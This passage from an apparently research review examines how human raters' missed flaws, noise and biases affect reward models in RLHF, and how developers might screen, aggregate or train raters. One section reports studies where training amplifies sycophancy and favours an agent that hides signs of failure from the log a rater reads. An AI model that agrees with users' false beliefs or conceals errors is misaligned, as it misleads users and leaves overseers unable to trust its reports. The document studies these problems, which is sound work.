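Researchers can check whether the log-odds in a dataset are additive, but passing this check is weak evidence that raters noticed the flaws, because a consistent preference for polish also produces additive log-odds. If raters pay equal attention to the content of every answer and also give each one some credit for its neatness, a Bradley–Terry model can represent their choices exactly, including the wrong ones.

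Xing ran the check on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as one item. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of the total variation, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). This excess is small, and low attention may not be the cause, because combining votes from many prompts and voters can produce the same pattern. The excess was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones, even though a subtle mistake in a proof is presumably also hard to see. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the excess was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.06).

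### The price of low attention

When raters notice a flaw only faintly, a developer can in principle make up for it with more labels. Xing calculates the minimum. Suppose the developer knows that one answer is better by $\delta$ but not which one, and wants to get this wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. Without defaults, the number of labels must be at least

$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

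For the checkout pair, with $\delta=2.2$ and a 5% risk of error, raters with a tenth of the experts' attention would have to supply at least 67 labels. Raters with a hundredth of it would need about 6,700, and with no attention, no number of labels would be enough. Each tenfold drop in attention multiplies the number of labels needed by a hundred, so a few labels from people who see the flaw can be more useful than thousands from people who barely see it.

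The formula is optimistic because it leaves out how raters choose when they miss the flaw. If they also favor polished responses by an unknown amount, more labels give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of the flaw and the polish, but don't separate the two.

This complicates the popular practice of saving money on labels by asking raters about the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label gives the most information about the gap when raters split evenly. Xing's model multiplies this information by $\beta^2$, so when $\beta$ is small, a label gives almost none even if raters split evenly. A program that selects pairs with even splits may keep sending the checkout pair to raters who can't judge it.

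Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In an older experiment on perception, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, while the time contained some. (The participants also differed about sixfold in how strongly the same difference affected their choices.)

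Timing raters would probably not expose the flaw in Answer B. Everyone in the bar experiment could see that there was an angle to judge. But a lay rater who has never heard of optional stopping has no reason to hesitate over the stopping rule, and may choose the friendlier answer as quickly as if the difference were obvious.

### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Xing treats raters as having a considered judgement they would reach with enough attention. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, uses a method from choice blindness research to question whether a recorded choice reflects anything so stable. In the original experiments, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

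Wu recruited 50people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from the public dataset that came from Anthropic's early assistant. After half of the choices, a new page showed an answer, presented as the participant's choice, and asked for a reason. On four of these pages, it was the answer the participant had rejected.

Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant had chosen an explanation of how people came to associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which said Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

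The 91% figure does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation and the platform records the original choice. Some participants may have noticed a swap but blamed a software fault or not wanted to complain. In about a third of cases, participants' reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they had evidently remembered something about it. In 21%, the reasons came from the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to trace to either answer. Participants also could not look back at both answers, whereas annotators often can.

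The experiment gives more reason to doubt raters' explanations. If someone can give a fluent reason for preferring an answer they rejected, a rater's praise for Answer B's clear steps is weak evidence that clarity decided the original choice. Asking raters to review their own labels may also catch few mistakes.

### Flipping labels at random

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. He took about 160,000 pairs from the same dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them, and trained two models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. He then tested both models on pairs whose labels he had not changed.

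Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller reward model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, it took about 33%. Accuracy, meaning how often the preferred answer scored higher, hardly changed at first. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

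Wu considers the shrinking gap a hidden loss that ordinary tests miss. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts much of it. If a share $f$ of labels flips at random, a preference of $p$ becomes

$$p'=p(1-f)+(1-p)f$$

Flipping 19% of labels reduces a 90% preference to 75%, which halves the reward gap from 2.20 to 1.10. When the preference is only slightly above 50%, halving the gap requires flipping 25% of labels. Both flip rates lie between Wu's two results. The gap doesn't change sign until more than half of the labels are wrong, which explains why accuracy holds up. A smaller gap is also appropriate for a model trained on less reliable labels, because it expresses less confidence.

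The accuracy figures understate how much the rankings changed, however. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. The flipped labels probably did not cause all of these changes, because two models that start from different random settings would also rank some pairs differently.

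In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip instead of flipping them at random. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps did little damage, but flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal. This suggests that mistakes may do the most harm on difficult pairs, where raters are most likely to make them.

Wu's result is hard to reconcile with earlier work on the same dataset. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, averaged their score gaps for each training pair, and then trained new models on one slice of the data at a time. Models trained on slices with average gaps near zero performed at about chance, so those labels seemed to contain almost no information, and flipping them should do little harm. Wu's result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on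 it.

Wu's last test was closer to how developers use a reward model. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The improvement over a random answer shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model, even the one trained on pure noise, gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from. That increase proves nothing, because the maximum of 64 numbers is nearly always larger than the maximum of four. (The model trained on noise was not ranking the answers at random, though. It tended to favour longer ones.)

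These experiments provide little evidence about subtle flaws. The judge in the last test was trained on crowdworkers' labels, so if they missed a kind of error, the judge probably misses it too. For example, an answer that recommends peeking could count as an improvement. Both reward models were also far smaller than the ones companies use, and the larger of the two handled flipped labels better. A random flip is also a different kind of mistake from failing to notice a flaw.

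### When mistakes cancel out

People often argue that individual rater mistakes hardly matter because a reward model averages over many labels. There is good evidence for this when the mistakes are random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly flipping labels did not affect reward models' performance until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models' confidence matched their accuracy better on one dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a theoretical reason, proving that a model that reproduces the order of the labels will probably also reproduce the true order if the labels contain few errors.

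In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. In one version they added Bradley–Terry noise, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the large model's true ranking. The quality of the best answers the small models could select still grew with the number of labels as it did without the noise, though slightly less regularly.

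Quality rises slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 increases this quantity by only about 40%, and doubling the 300,000 adds less than 3%. A company that already has many labels therefore gains little by buying more of the same kind.

All of these studies assume that raters' mistakes fall on both sides of the truth. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that if the effects distorting raters' choices are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act as noise, which more labels reduce. If the effects mostly push in the same direction, they remain after averaging, even when the raters never influence one another. They study raters under stress and offer no data on how often stress shifts choices, but the same arithmetic applies to raters who share a preference for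 polished answers.

Suppose two large datasets each have 30% of their labels wrong. In the first, the mistakes are spread randomly, so 70% of the labels are correct for each kind of pair, and the reward model can learn to order all the pairs correctly. In the second, the mistakes are concentrated in the 30% of pairs whose flaws no rater can see, so the model learns the wrong order for every one of those pairs.

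Developers usually test a reward model on labels held back from training. In the first dataset, a perfect reward model would agree with 70% of those labels. In the second, a model that had learned all the raters' mistakes would agree with 100%, so the test would favour it even though it recommends peeking.

Research on noisy labels doesn't always capture this difference, even when it uses the word "systematic". In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, and systematic noise moves each rating one level up or down with equal probability, so the shifts largely cancel. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer, because the chance of a wrong label depends on the pair. Common training methods lost accuracy sharply as more labels flipped. A method that estimated each pair's chance of a flip did better, and its estimates were close to the true values.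 But the researchers had generated the flips themselves, and Xing's result suggests that no method can estimate these chances for real raters without assumptions about how they make mistakes.

Cleaning the data can even make things worse. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average score from Wang and colleagues' ten reward models was higher for the answer that the rater had rejected. In one pair, about how to study efficiently, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice. Many of these labels do look like mistakes, and flipping or softening them improved the reward model.

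The method finds labels that contradict the rest of the data. If lay raters who favor the more polished response supply nine tenths of the labels on pairs like the checkout pair, the experts' votes for A will stand out. The method could then treat those votes as errors and reverse them.

### How training finds what raters miss

The gap of −0.20 in the checkout example seems too small to matter, since 45% of the labels still favour the sound answer. Training can turn it into a strong preference. If $\tau$ is the size of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is

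$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\tau}$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of an answer before and after training. Suppose that the language model first gives A and B equally often. With $\tau=0.1$, a gap of −0.20 leads it to give B 88% of the time. With the gap of 0.16 from experts and guessers, it would give A 83% of the time. As the penalty weakens, the size of the gap matters less and its sign matters more.

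Selection also favours any other error that raises an answer's score. That score is the answer's true quality plus the reward model's error, so the highest-scoring answer tends to be both good and overrated. If quality and error vary equally and independently, the highest-scoring of 64 answers will score about 3.3 standard deviations of quality above average, but only half of that margin will come from higher quality.

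In this simple case, quality still rises, just more slowly than the score. It can fall when the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard demonstration. A large "gold" reward model played the part of the human raters, and smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from its labels. The researchers selected answers with a proxy and measured their quality with the gold model. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve

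$$R=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Quality rises at first, peaks at $d=a/2b$ and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps going up. This is called overoptimisation.

How far developers can safely optimise against the proxy depends on how much it has learned from the labels. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Slower growth wastes some of the information in the labels, and faster growth risks overoptimisation.

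In these experiments, the gold model's judgement is correct by definition, so the proxies go wrong only because they are small or have seen too few labels. Human raters who miss a flaw add an error that even a perfect proxy would copy. If the same raters also judge the finished model, their approval may keep rising while quality falls, as it did when readers and programmers judged the model's wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study.

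In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's false belief. With light optimisation, sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers score higher on average than other answers. With heavy optimisation, only the top scores matter, so a few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase it, even if sycophantic answers score worse on average.

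The model must also show the fault before training. In their equations, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model shows the fault before training. The change is therefore zero for a language model that never recommends peeking, since there are no such answers to reward, and largest for one that recommends it half the time.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's false belief. In the second case, the rater misses a flaw, as in the checkout pair. If the shop owner had written that they planned to check the results every day, a rater who thought this sensible would see Answer B as both good advice and helpful confirmation.

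To see how often reward models favour such answers, the researchers added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The reward models could have been responding partly to style, because the language model was told to agree or correct, and the two sets of answers may have differed in tone as well as content.

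Raters can also be misled when they see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that carries out tasks in a computer's terminal while the rater reads only a log of the output. Under some conditions, training favours an agent that hides signs of failure from the log, because the rater then overestimates how well the task went. If the agent occasionally hides errors, even without intending to deceive, and the rater approves of the result, training reinforces the hiding. The flaw in Answer B doesn't need to be hidden, because the lay rater can read the faulty instruction and still approve of it.

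Optimisation strengthens good judgements as well as bad ones. When Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N selection with increasing numbers of candidates, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement and more truthful on questions where the scores favoured the correction.

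## Selecting raters who can discriminate

A reward model can learn that Answer B is wrong only if enough of its labels come from people who noticed the error. Developers can get more of these labels by hiring statisticians, or by testing raters and keeping the ones who pass. But a test that improves labels about statistics can make labels about tone worse, so developers first have to decide what they want from their raters.

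### What raters are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time for. In the evidence role, they provide information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or public opinion. In the authority role, they have some right to decide because they represent the public.

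| Role | Coyne's example | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who choose as the designers would |
| Evidence about facts | Is this advice on medication dosage correct? | People who know the subject |
| Evidence about preferences | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion |
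| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random, representative sample |

Subject expertise clearly qualifies a rater only when the ratings serve as evidence about facts. Under extension it could even be a handicap, since a rater who objects to peeking would not judge as a designer who has never heard of it would. But designers usually want the chatbot's statistics to be correct, whatever they personally believe, and Coyne accepts that in such cases they should choose raters for their ability to get the facts right.

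The role depends on the question as well as the topic. There is a fact about who won the election, but Coyne gives the question to the public because it asks whether a chatbot should take a stance. (One might reply that a representative panel could vote for silence about a plain fact.)

When the goal is to measure raters' own preferences, there is a good case for keeping lay raters and not screening them. Statisticians, for example, are a poor source on whether shop owners find Answer A too dry to finish. Coyne describes it as self-defeating to recruit people to represent a community and then remove those who disagree with the designers. InstructGPT's team used about 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off for applicants. That was reasonable for extension, which is how Coyne classifies the project, but it would have invalidated a survey of public opinion.

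The question "which answer is better?" doesn't tell raters which role to take. One rater may guess at company policy, another may check the facts and a third may report personal taste. Coyne suspects that this confusion explains some of the low agreement between raters, and recommends splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own raters. For the checkout pair, statisticians could say which answer's stopping rule gives a valid test, and shop owners could say which they would rather follow. Only the statisticians would need to pass a test of discrimination.

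### Questions with known answers

The most direct test uses golden questions, which are pairs whose correct answer the developer already knows. The developer mixes them with ordinary pairs and checks how often each rater gets them right.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tied raters' pay to their answers on golden questions. Each of 90 Prolific raters chose the safer of two answers to nine prompts. Two of the prompts were golden, and raters who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The golden prompts looked like any others to half of the raters, while the rest saw golden prompts that included an instruction such as "select Response 2 to get the bonus".

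Raters who passed the disguised questions answered 92.2% of the other seven questions correctly, compared with 81.1% for raters who failed. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions seem to separate careful raters from careless ones slightly better. But each of the seven questions is worth 14 points of a rater's score, and each condition had only 45 raters, so the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance.

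These golden questions would not identify raters who can detect subtle flaws. The answer pairs were chosen because a reward model was more than 99.99% certain about them. In one, the user wants to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media, and one answer advises against it while the other gives instructions. Anybody who reads both answers can pick the safer one, so the question tests attention. A rater who guessed would also pass both questions a quarter of the time.

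A reward model trained on lay raters' labels would probably have low confidence in its prediction for the checkout pair, so the method would leave the pair out. If the model instead predicted with high confidence that B was better, the answer key would be wrong and the statisticians would lose their bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could check the final set, which should catch such cases.

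Golden questions for subtle flaws therefore need an answer key from another source, such as a simulation of peeking or a fact that specialists regard as settled. They also need to control for polish. The developer can write a sound answer, copy it with only the stopping rule changed, and then make a friendly and a dry version of each. The sound answer should be the friendly one in half of the test pairs and the dry one in the other half. A rater who follows polish will get every pair right in the first half and every pair wrong in the second, while a rater who guesses will get about half right in each.

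Two questions are far too few for a screening test. On a test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 15, a rater who is right 90% of the time will pass 99% of the time, while a guesser will pass only 2% of the time. But if just one applicant in twenty is that accurate and the rest are guessing, more than a quarter of the people who pass will be guessers. A second test of the same length would remove nearly all of them.

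The bonus creates a further problem, because raters adjust their effort to the test. If effort stayed fixed, the chance of misjudging a rater would fall exponentially as the developer added golden questions. But a rater who is almost certain to pass can work a little less hard with little risk of failing, and a longer test lowers that risk further. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between what the developer gets and what it would get if it could observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces the gap by a factor of about 2.4.

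Their model also assumes that a fully committed rater chooses as the ideal rater would, so raters fall short only through lack of effort. That fits the crowdworkers who overlooked ten cups of coffee a day, but a lay rater who doesn't know that the stopping rule is worth looking up won't learn this from being offered a bonus.

### Consistency without an answer key

For many tasks nobody has a key. Weiss and Shanteau proposed a test for this situation in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that an expert must respond differently to different things and similarly to similar things, and combined the two requirements in the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) ratio:

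$$\text{CWS}=\frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

To calculate it, a developer has each rater score several answers more than once. With two scores per answer, discrimination is twice the variance of the answers' average scores. Inconsistency is the variance between the two scores for the same answer, averaged over the answers. Here are three invented raters who score four checkout answers twice each, from 1 to 10:

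| Answer | Statistician | Follows polish | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and friendly | 8, 9 | 8, 9 | 7, 4 |
| Sound and dry | 9, 8 | 3, 2 | 3, 6 |
| Flawed and friendly | 2, 3 | 9, 8 | 8, 5 |
| Flawed and dry | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 6, 9 |
| CWS ratio | 48 | 48 | 0.7 |

The ratio identifies the guesser but gives the other two raters the same score, because a rater can score well just by consistently favoring polish. Weiss and Shanteau knew of this weakness. Larrick and Feiler illustrate it with an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars without ever predicting anything.

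*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target. Participants' rankings by CWS ratio and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is impressive because the calculation used only how far each ball rolled, not where the target was. Closeness to the group's average answer tracked accuracy better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. But the average was a good stand-in for the right answer because these participants knew how to add and putt, and it would not be for lay raters judging peeking.

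Results from less mechanical tasks are mixed. In one study that Weiss and colleagues cite, trained ergonomists had higher ratios than other professionals when judging patients' risk of arm disorders. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the ratio.

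A developer can make the ratio a stricter test by calculating it only among equally polished answers. For the two friendly answers in the table, the statistician's ratio is 72 and the polish-follower's is 0. This still requires no answer key, because the developer can match two answers for friendliness without knowing which is correct. However, it removes only the surface cues the developer thought of. Raters may also remember their first score and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

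### Removing inconsistent raters

A simpler approach is to drop raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found such contradictions in two public datasets. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

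In the dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency didn't average out. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't screen them out with a questionnaire.

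These results show that filtering changes the labels, but without an answer key they can't show whether it improves them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Part of the 13-point difference could come from the scale. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, so a filter for consistency favours people who call everything harmful. The CWS ratio would catch this rater, because someone who gives every prompt the same score doesn't discriminate between prompts at all.

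Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistency checks miss raters who misunderstand the criterion in the same way every time. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "encouraging" will pass these checks.

### Estimating error rates from overlapping labels

If several raters label the same pairs, a developer can estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among them. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It assumes that each answer belongs to a true class, such as sound or flawed, and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label to answers in each class. *AGORA* (2026) explains that the method finds the class frequencies and error rates that make the observed labels most probable.

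In practice, the calculation starts with a guess at the true classes, usually the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater departs from them, recalculates the classes with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If $\pi_c$ is the frequency of class $c$ and $C_j(y_j\mid c)$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the label $y_j$ to an answer of that class, then

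$$P(c\mid y_1,\dots,y_m)\;\propto\;\pi_c\prod_{j=1}^{m}C_j(y_j\mid c)$$

Suppose sound and flawed answers are equally common. A rater who is right 90% of the time calls an answer flawed, and two raters who are right 60% of the time call it sound. The odds that it is flawed are $9\times(0.4/0.6)^2=4$ to 1, a probability of 80%. The better rater's judgment outweighs the other two, but a majority vote would call the answer sound.

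The multiplication is valid only if raters' mistakes are independent once the true class is fixed. Suppose nine lay raters always choose the more polished answer in a pair, one statistician always chooses the statistically sound answer, and these are the same answer in half of the pairs. Because the nine agree, the method treats the more polished answer as the correct one and rates them as highly accurate. The statistician matches the method's answer only half of the time, as someone guessing would, and so gets no weight.

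Later methods don't necessarily avoid this problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that researchers have added rater skill and item difficulty to the model but typically still assume independence. Panels of AI judges have the same problem, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that these models share training data and methods. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates how much independent evidence can be lost. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, nine judges provide as much evidence as two independent ones when the average correlation $\rho$ between their errors is about 0.44.

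Adding golden questions, with known answers, would help. If the developer fixes the true class of a few dozen pairs with subtle flaws, the results will show that the nine lay raters do no better than chance on them and that the statistician does much better. The overlapping labels can then refine these estimates of rater accuracy instead of being their only source.

### Skill that varies by subject

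Instead of giving each rater a single reliability score, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let reliability depend on both the rater and the comparison. In their model, the probability that a rater prefers the first of two options is

$$P=\sigma\big(\beta(q)\,(r_1-r_2)\big)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the options' true values and $\beta(q)$ is the rater's reliability on comparison $q$. For a statistician, $\beta$ would be high for the checkout pair and close to zero for a question about dosage.

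Tests of the idea used two standard simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and making a figure walk, and four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task. In the walking task, the final reward was 890 when the program picked the most reliable teacher for each comparison and 259 when it picked one at random. In the pole task, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but this gain is uncertain because results varied so much across the five runs.

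The program had a large advantage because it had exact information about each teacher's reliability. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has this information about people. Some comparisons also fell outside every teacher's speciality. A chatbot's answer can easily fall outside any single rater's speciality, for example when advice about a checkout test also covers data protection law. A statistician and a lawyer should then judge separate parts of the answer.

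With real raters, a developer could estimate $\beta$ by running golden questions in each subject. Twenty pairs in each of ten subjects makes 200 pairs per rater, which is manageable for people who will label thousands. A diploma is easier to check but covers a whole discipline, whereas experience suggests that a rater's skill can be limited to a few breeds of dog.

### What expert labels cost

The price of a label depends largely on how long the rater spends on it. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) paid people €14 an hour to compare pairs of programs and expected about 90 pairs an hour, or €0.16 per pair. When raters also had to write down their reasons, the estimate fell to six pairs an hour at about €15, or €2.50 per pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their trained readers of fiction $7.50 per pair.

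Cheap labels often cost more than the advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Locally recruited students cost $68.75 per 100 and were right 80.8% of the time. The paper lists crowdworkers as cheaper per 100 correct examples, at $59.82 compared with $85.13, but this uses the price before the discards. Including the discards, at the same accuracy, the crowdworkers' figure would be about $136.

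For subtle flaws, the comparison depends on how much lay raters notice. A majority of three experts picks the sound checkout answer at least 95% of the time. If lay raters have a tenth of the experts' attention and no bias towards polished answers, it would take about 220 of their votes to match that. At €0.16 each, those votes would cost roughly €34, so experts are cheaper if they charge less than about €11 per label, which covers nearly ten minutes of work at €70 an hour.

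Expert labelling is limited by the number of available experts as well as by money. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared several kinds of annotator, warns that this shortage would make expert labelling hard to arrange on a large scale. Its researchers paid crowdworkers about £0.41 for each example with three labels. They estimated that a language model on their own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a US cent per example, and a leading commercial model about 36 cents.

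### Which pairs to send to people

These prices make it attractive to label most pairs with an AI judge and send only the rest to people, but it is hard to choose which pairs to send.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two reasons an AI judge can be uncertain. Sometimes the experts themselves disagree, and asking another one won't settle the question. At other times the judge can't predict what experts would say, and a few expert labels will correct this. Lail fits a small statistical model to existing labels to estimate each kind of uncertainty, then sends experts the items where the second kind is high. On a dataset with many human labels per item, this removed 83% more error than selecting by total uncertainty, for the same number of expert labels. However, sending experts the items with the fewest labels so far worked just as well, so the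 statistical model may not be necessary.

Neither approach protects against a judge that is confident and wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a system that accepts a judge's verdict when the judge's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the pair to a second model, GPT-6. Setting the threshold with 384 labelled pairs instead of 96 reduced the typical share of pairs passed on from 32% to 13% and the risk of error from 5.2% to 2.9%. But mistakes the first judge makes with confidence above the threshold never reach GPT-6. The labelled pairs also came from the same benchmarks as the test pairs, so the threshold might work less well on new subjects.

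An AI judge that has learned to prefer Answer B would be confident about the checkout pair, so no statistician would see it. The developer can guard against this by also sending experts a random sample of pairs, regardless of the judge's confidence. If the judge is confidently wrong about 1% of pairs, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such mistake. Finding one gives the developer a reason to check every other answer on the same subject.

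Some researchers doubt that lay raters are still useful for this work. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, writes that reward models and automatic measures already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best annotations can improve them further. Gehrmann cites other work for this claim and doesn't test it, but it fits some of the evidence from translation, where automatic measures agreed with professionals' rankings more closely than crowdworkers did. AI judges have also improved a great deal since then.

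The claim is plausible for facts, but a reward model can outperform each of the raters who trained it and still share their blind spots. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the instructions for an AI system that assigns questions say that AI does better than lay raters on most items in one benchmark, but that lay people with internet access clearly do better on a small, critical set. When the aim is to learn what lay people prefer, a model can only predict their answers.

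### Whose views remain

The people each of these filters removes may have something in common besides poor judgement. A statistics test would leave few shop owners in the pool, and if the remaining raters also judged tone, the chatbot would be trained to write for statisticians. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, removing inconsistent raters made the verdicts on harm stricter. If the question is what the public finds acceptable, that changes the result without any evidence that the removed raters were wrong about their own opinions.

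Variety among raters can matter even when they are judging facts. Coyne draws on the philosophical argument that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. For example, a former patient who had suicidal thoughts may know which sentence in a psychiatrist's correct advice would have made them stop reading. A test written by psychiatrists would probably miss this expertise.

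Asking each group a different question reduces the conflict, but the developer still has to combine their judgments. The developer could let experts reject answers with serious errors and let a representative sample choose among the rest. With the checkout pair, A would win because the experts would reject B before the shop owners saw it, and the developer would know to ask for a friendlier version of A. Such a veto is harder to justify when the experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about disclaimers. Coyne doesn't offer a formula for these cases, and treats how to weigh one value against another as a further choice between extension, evidence and authority.

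## Training raters, and giving them help

Screening can only find raters who already notice subtle flaws. If there are too few of them, or they cost too much, a developer can try to train other raters, or give them help such as an AI's criticism of each answer. Most experiments on such training used images rather than text, so applying their results to AI answers takes some guesswork.

### One minute of instruction

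Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, so they don't spend money feeding birds that will never lay. Professional chick sexers look at each bird's genital region for about half a second and sort around 1,000 an hour, with over 98% accuracy. Most people can't see the difference. The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled over one set of pictures, on and off, for almost two decades.

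For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple contrast. A bump the size of a pinhead is convex in males and flat or concave in females.

They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience with chicks judged the sex of 18 birds from pictures. The participants at one university then read the sheet, while those at another did not. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a different order.

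| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Read the instructions | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| No instructions | 59.0% correct | 54.1% correct |

If the participants had no bias towards either sex, the instructions raised their $d'$ from about 0.5 to 2.0.

Five professional sexers got only 72% of these pictures right, but this doesn't show that novices who had read the sheet for a minute were better at the job. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and sexers normally handle live birds, whose bump they can press to see its shape more clearly. The novices had also seen the same 18 pictures a minute earlier. Their pattern of errors is better evidence that they had learned something real. After they read the sheet, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' across the 18 pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82, so they were probably using much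 the same feature as the professionals.

The professionals had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram. They estimated that they had needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and over three years to reach their best, around 99.4%, partly because some types are rare. They also had good feedback, since two sexers who disagreed about a bird could cut it open and look. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone who was right less than 97% of the time would have lost money.

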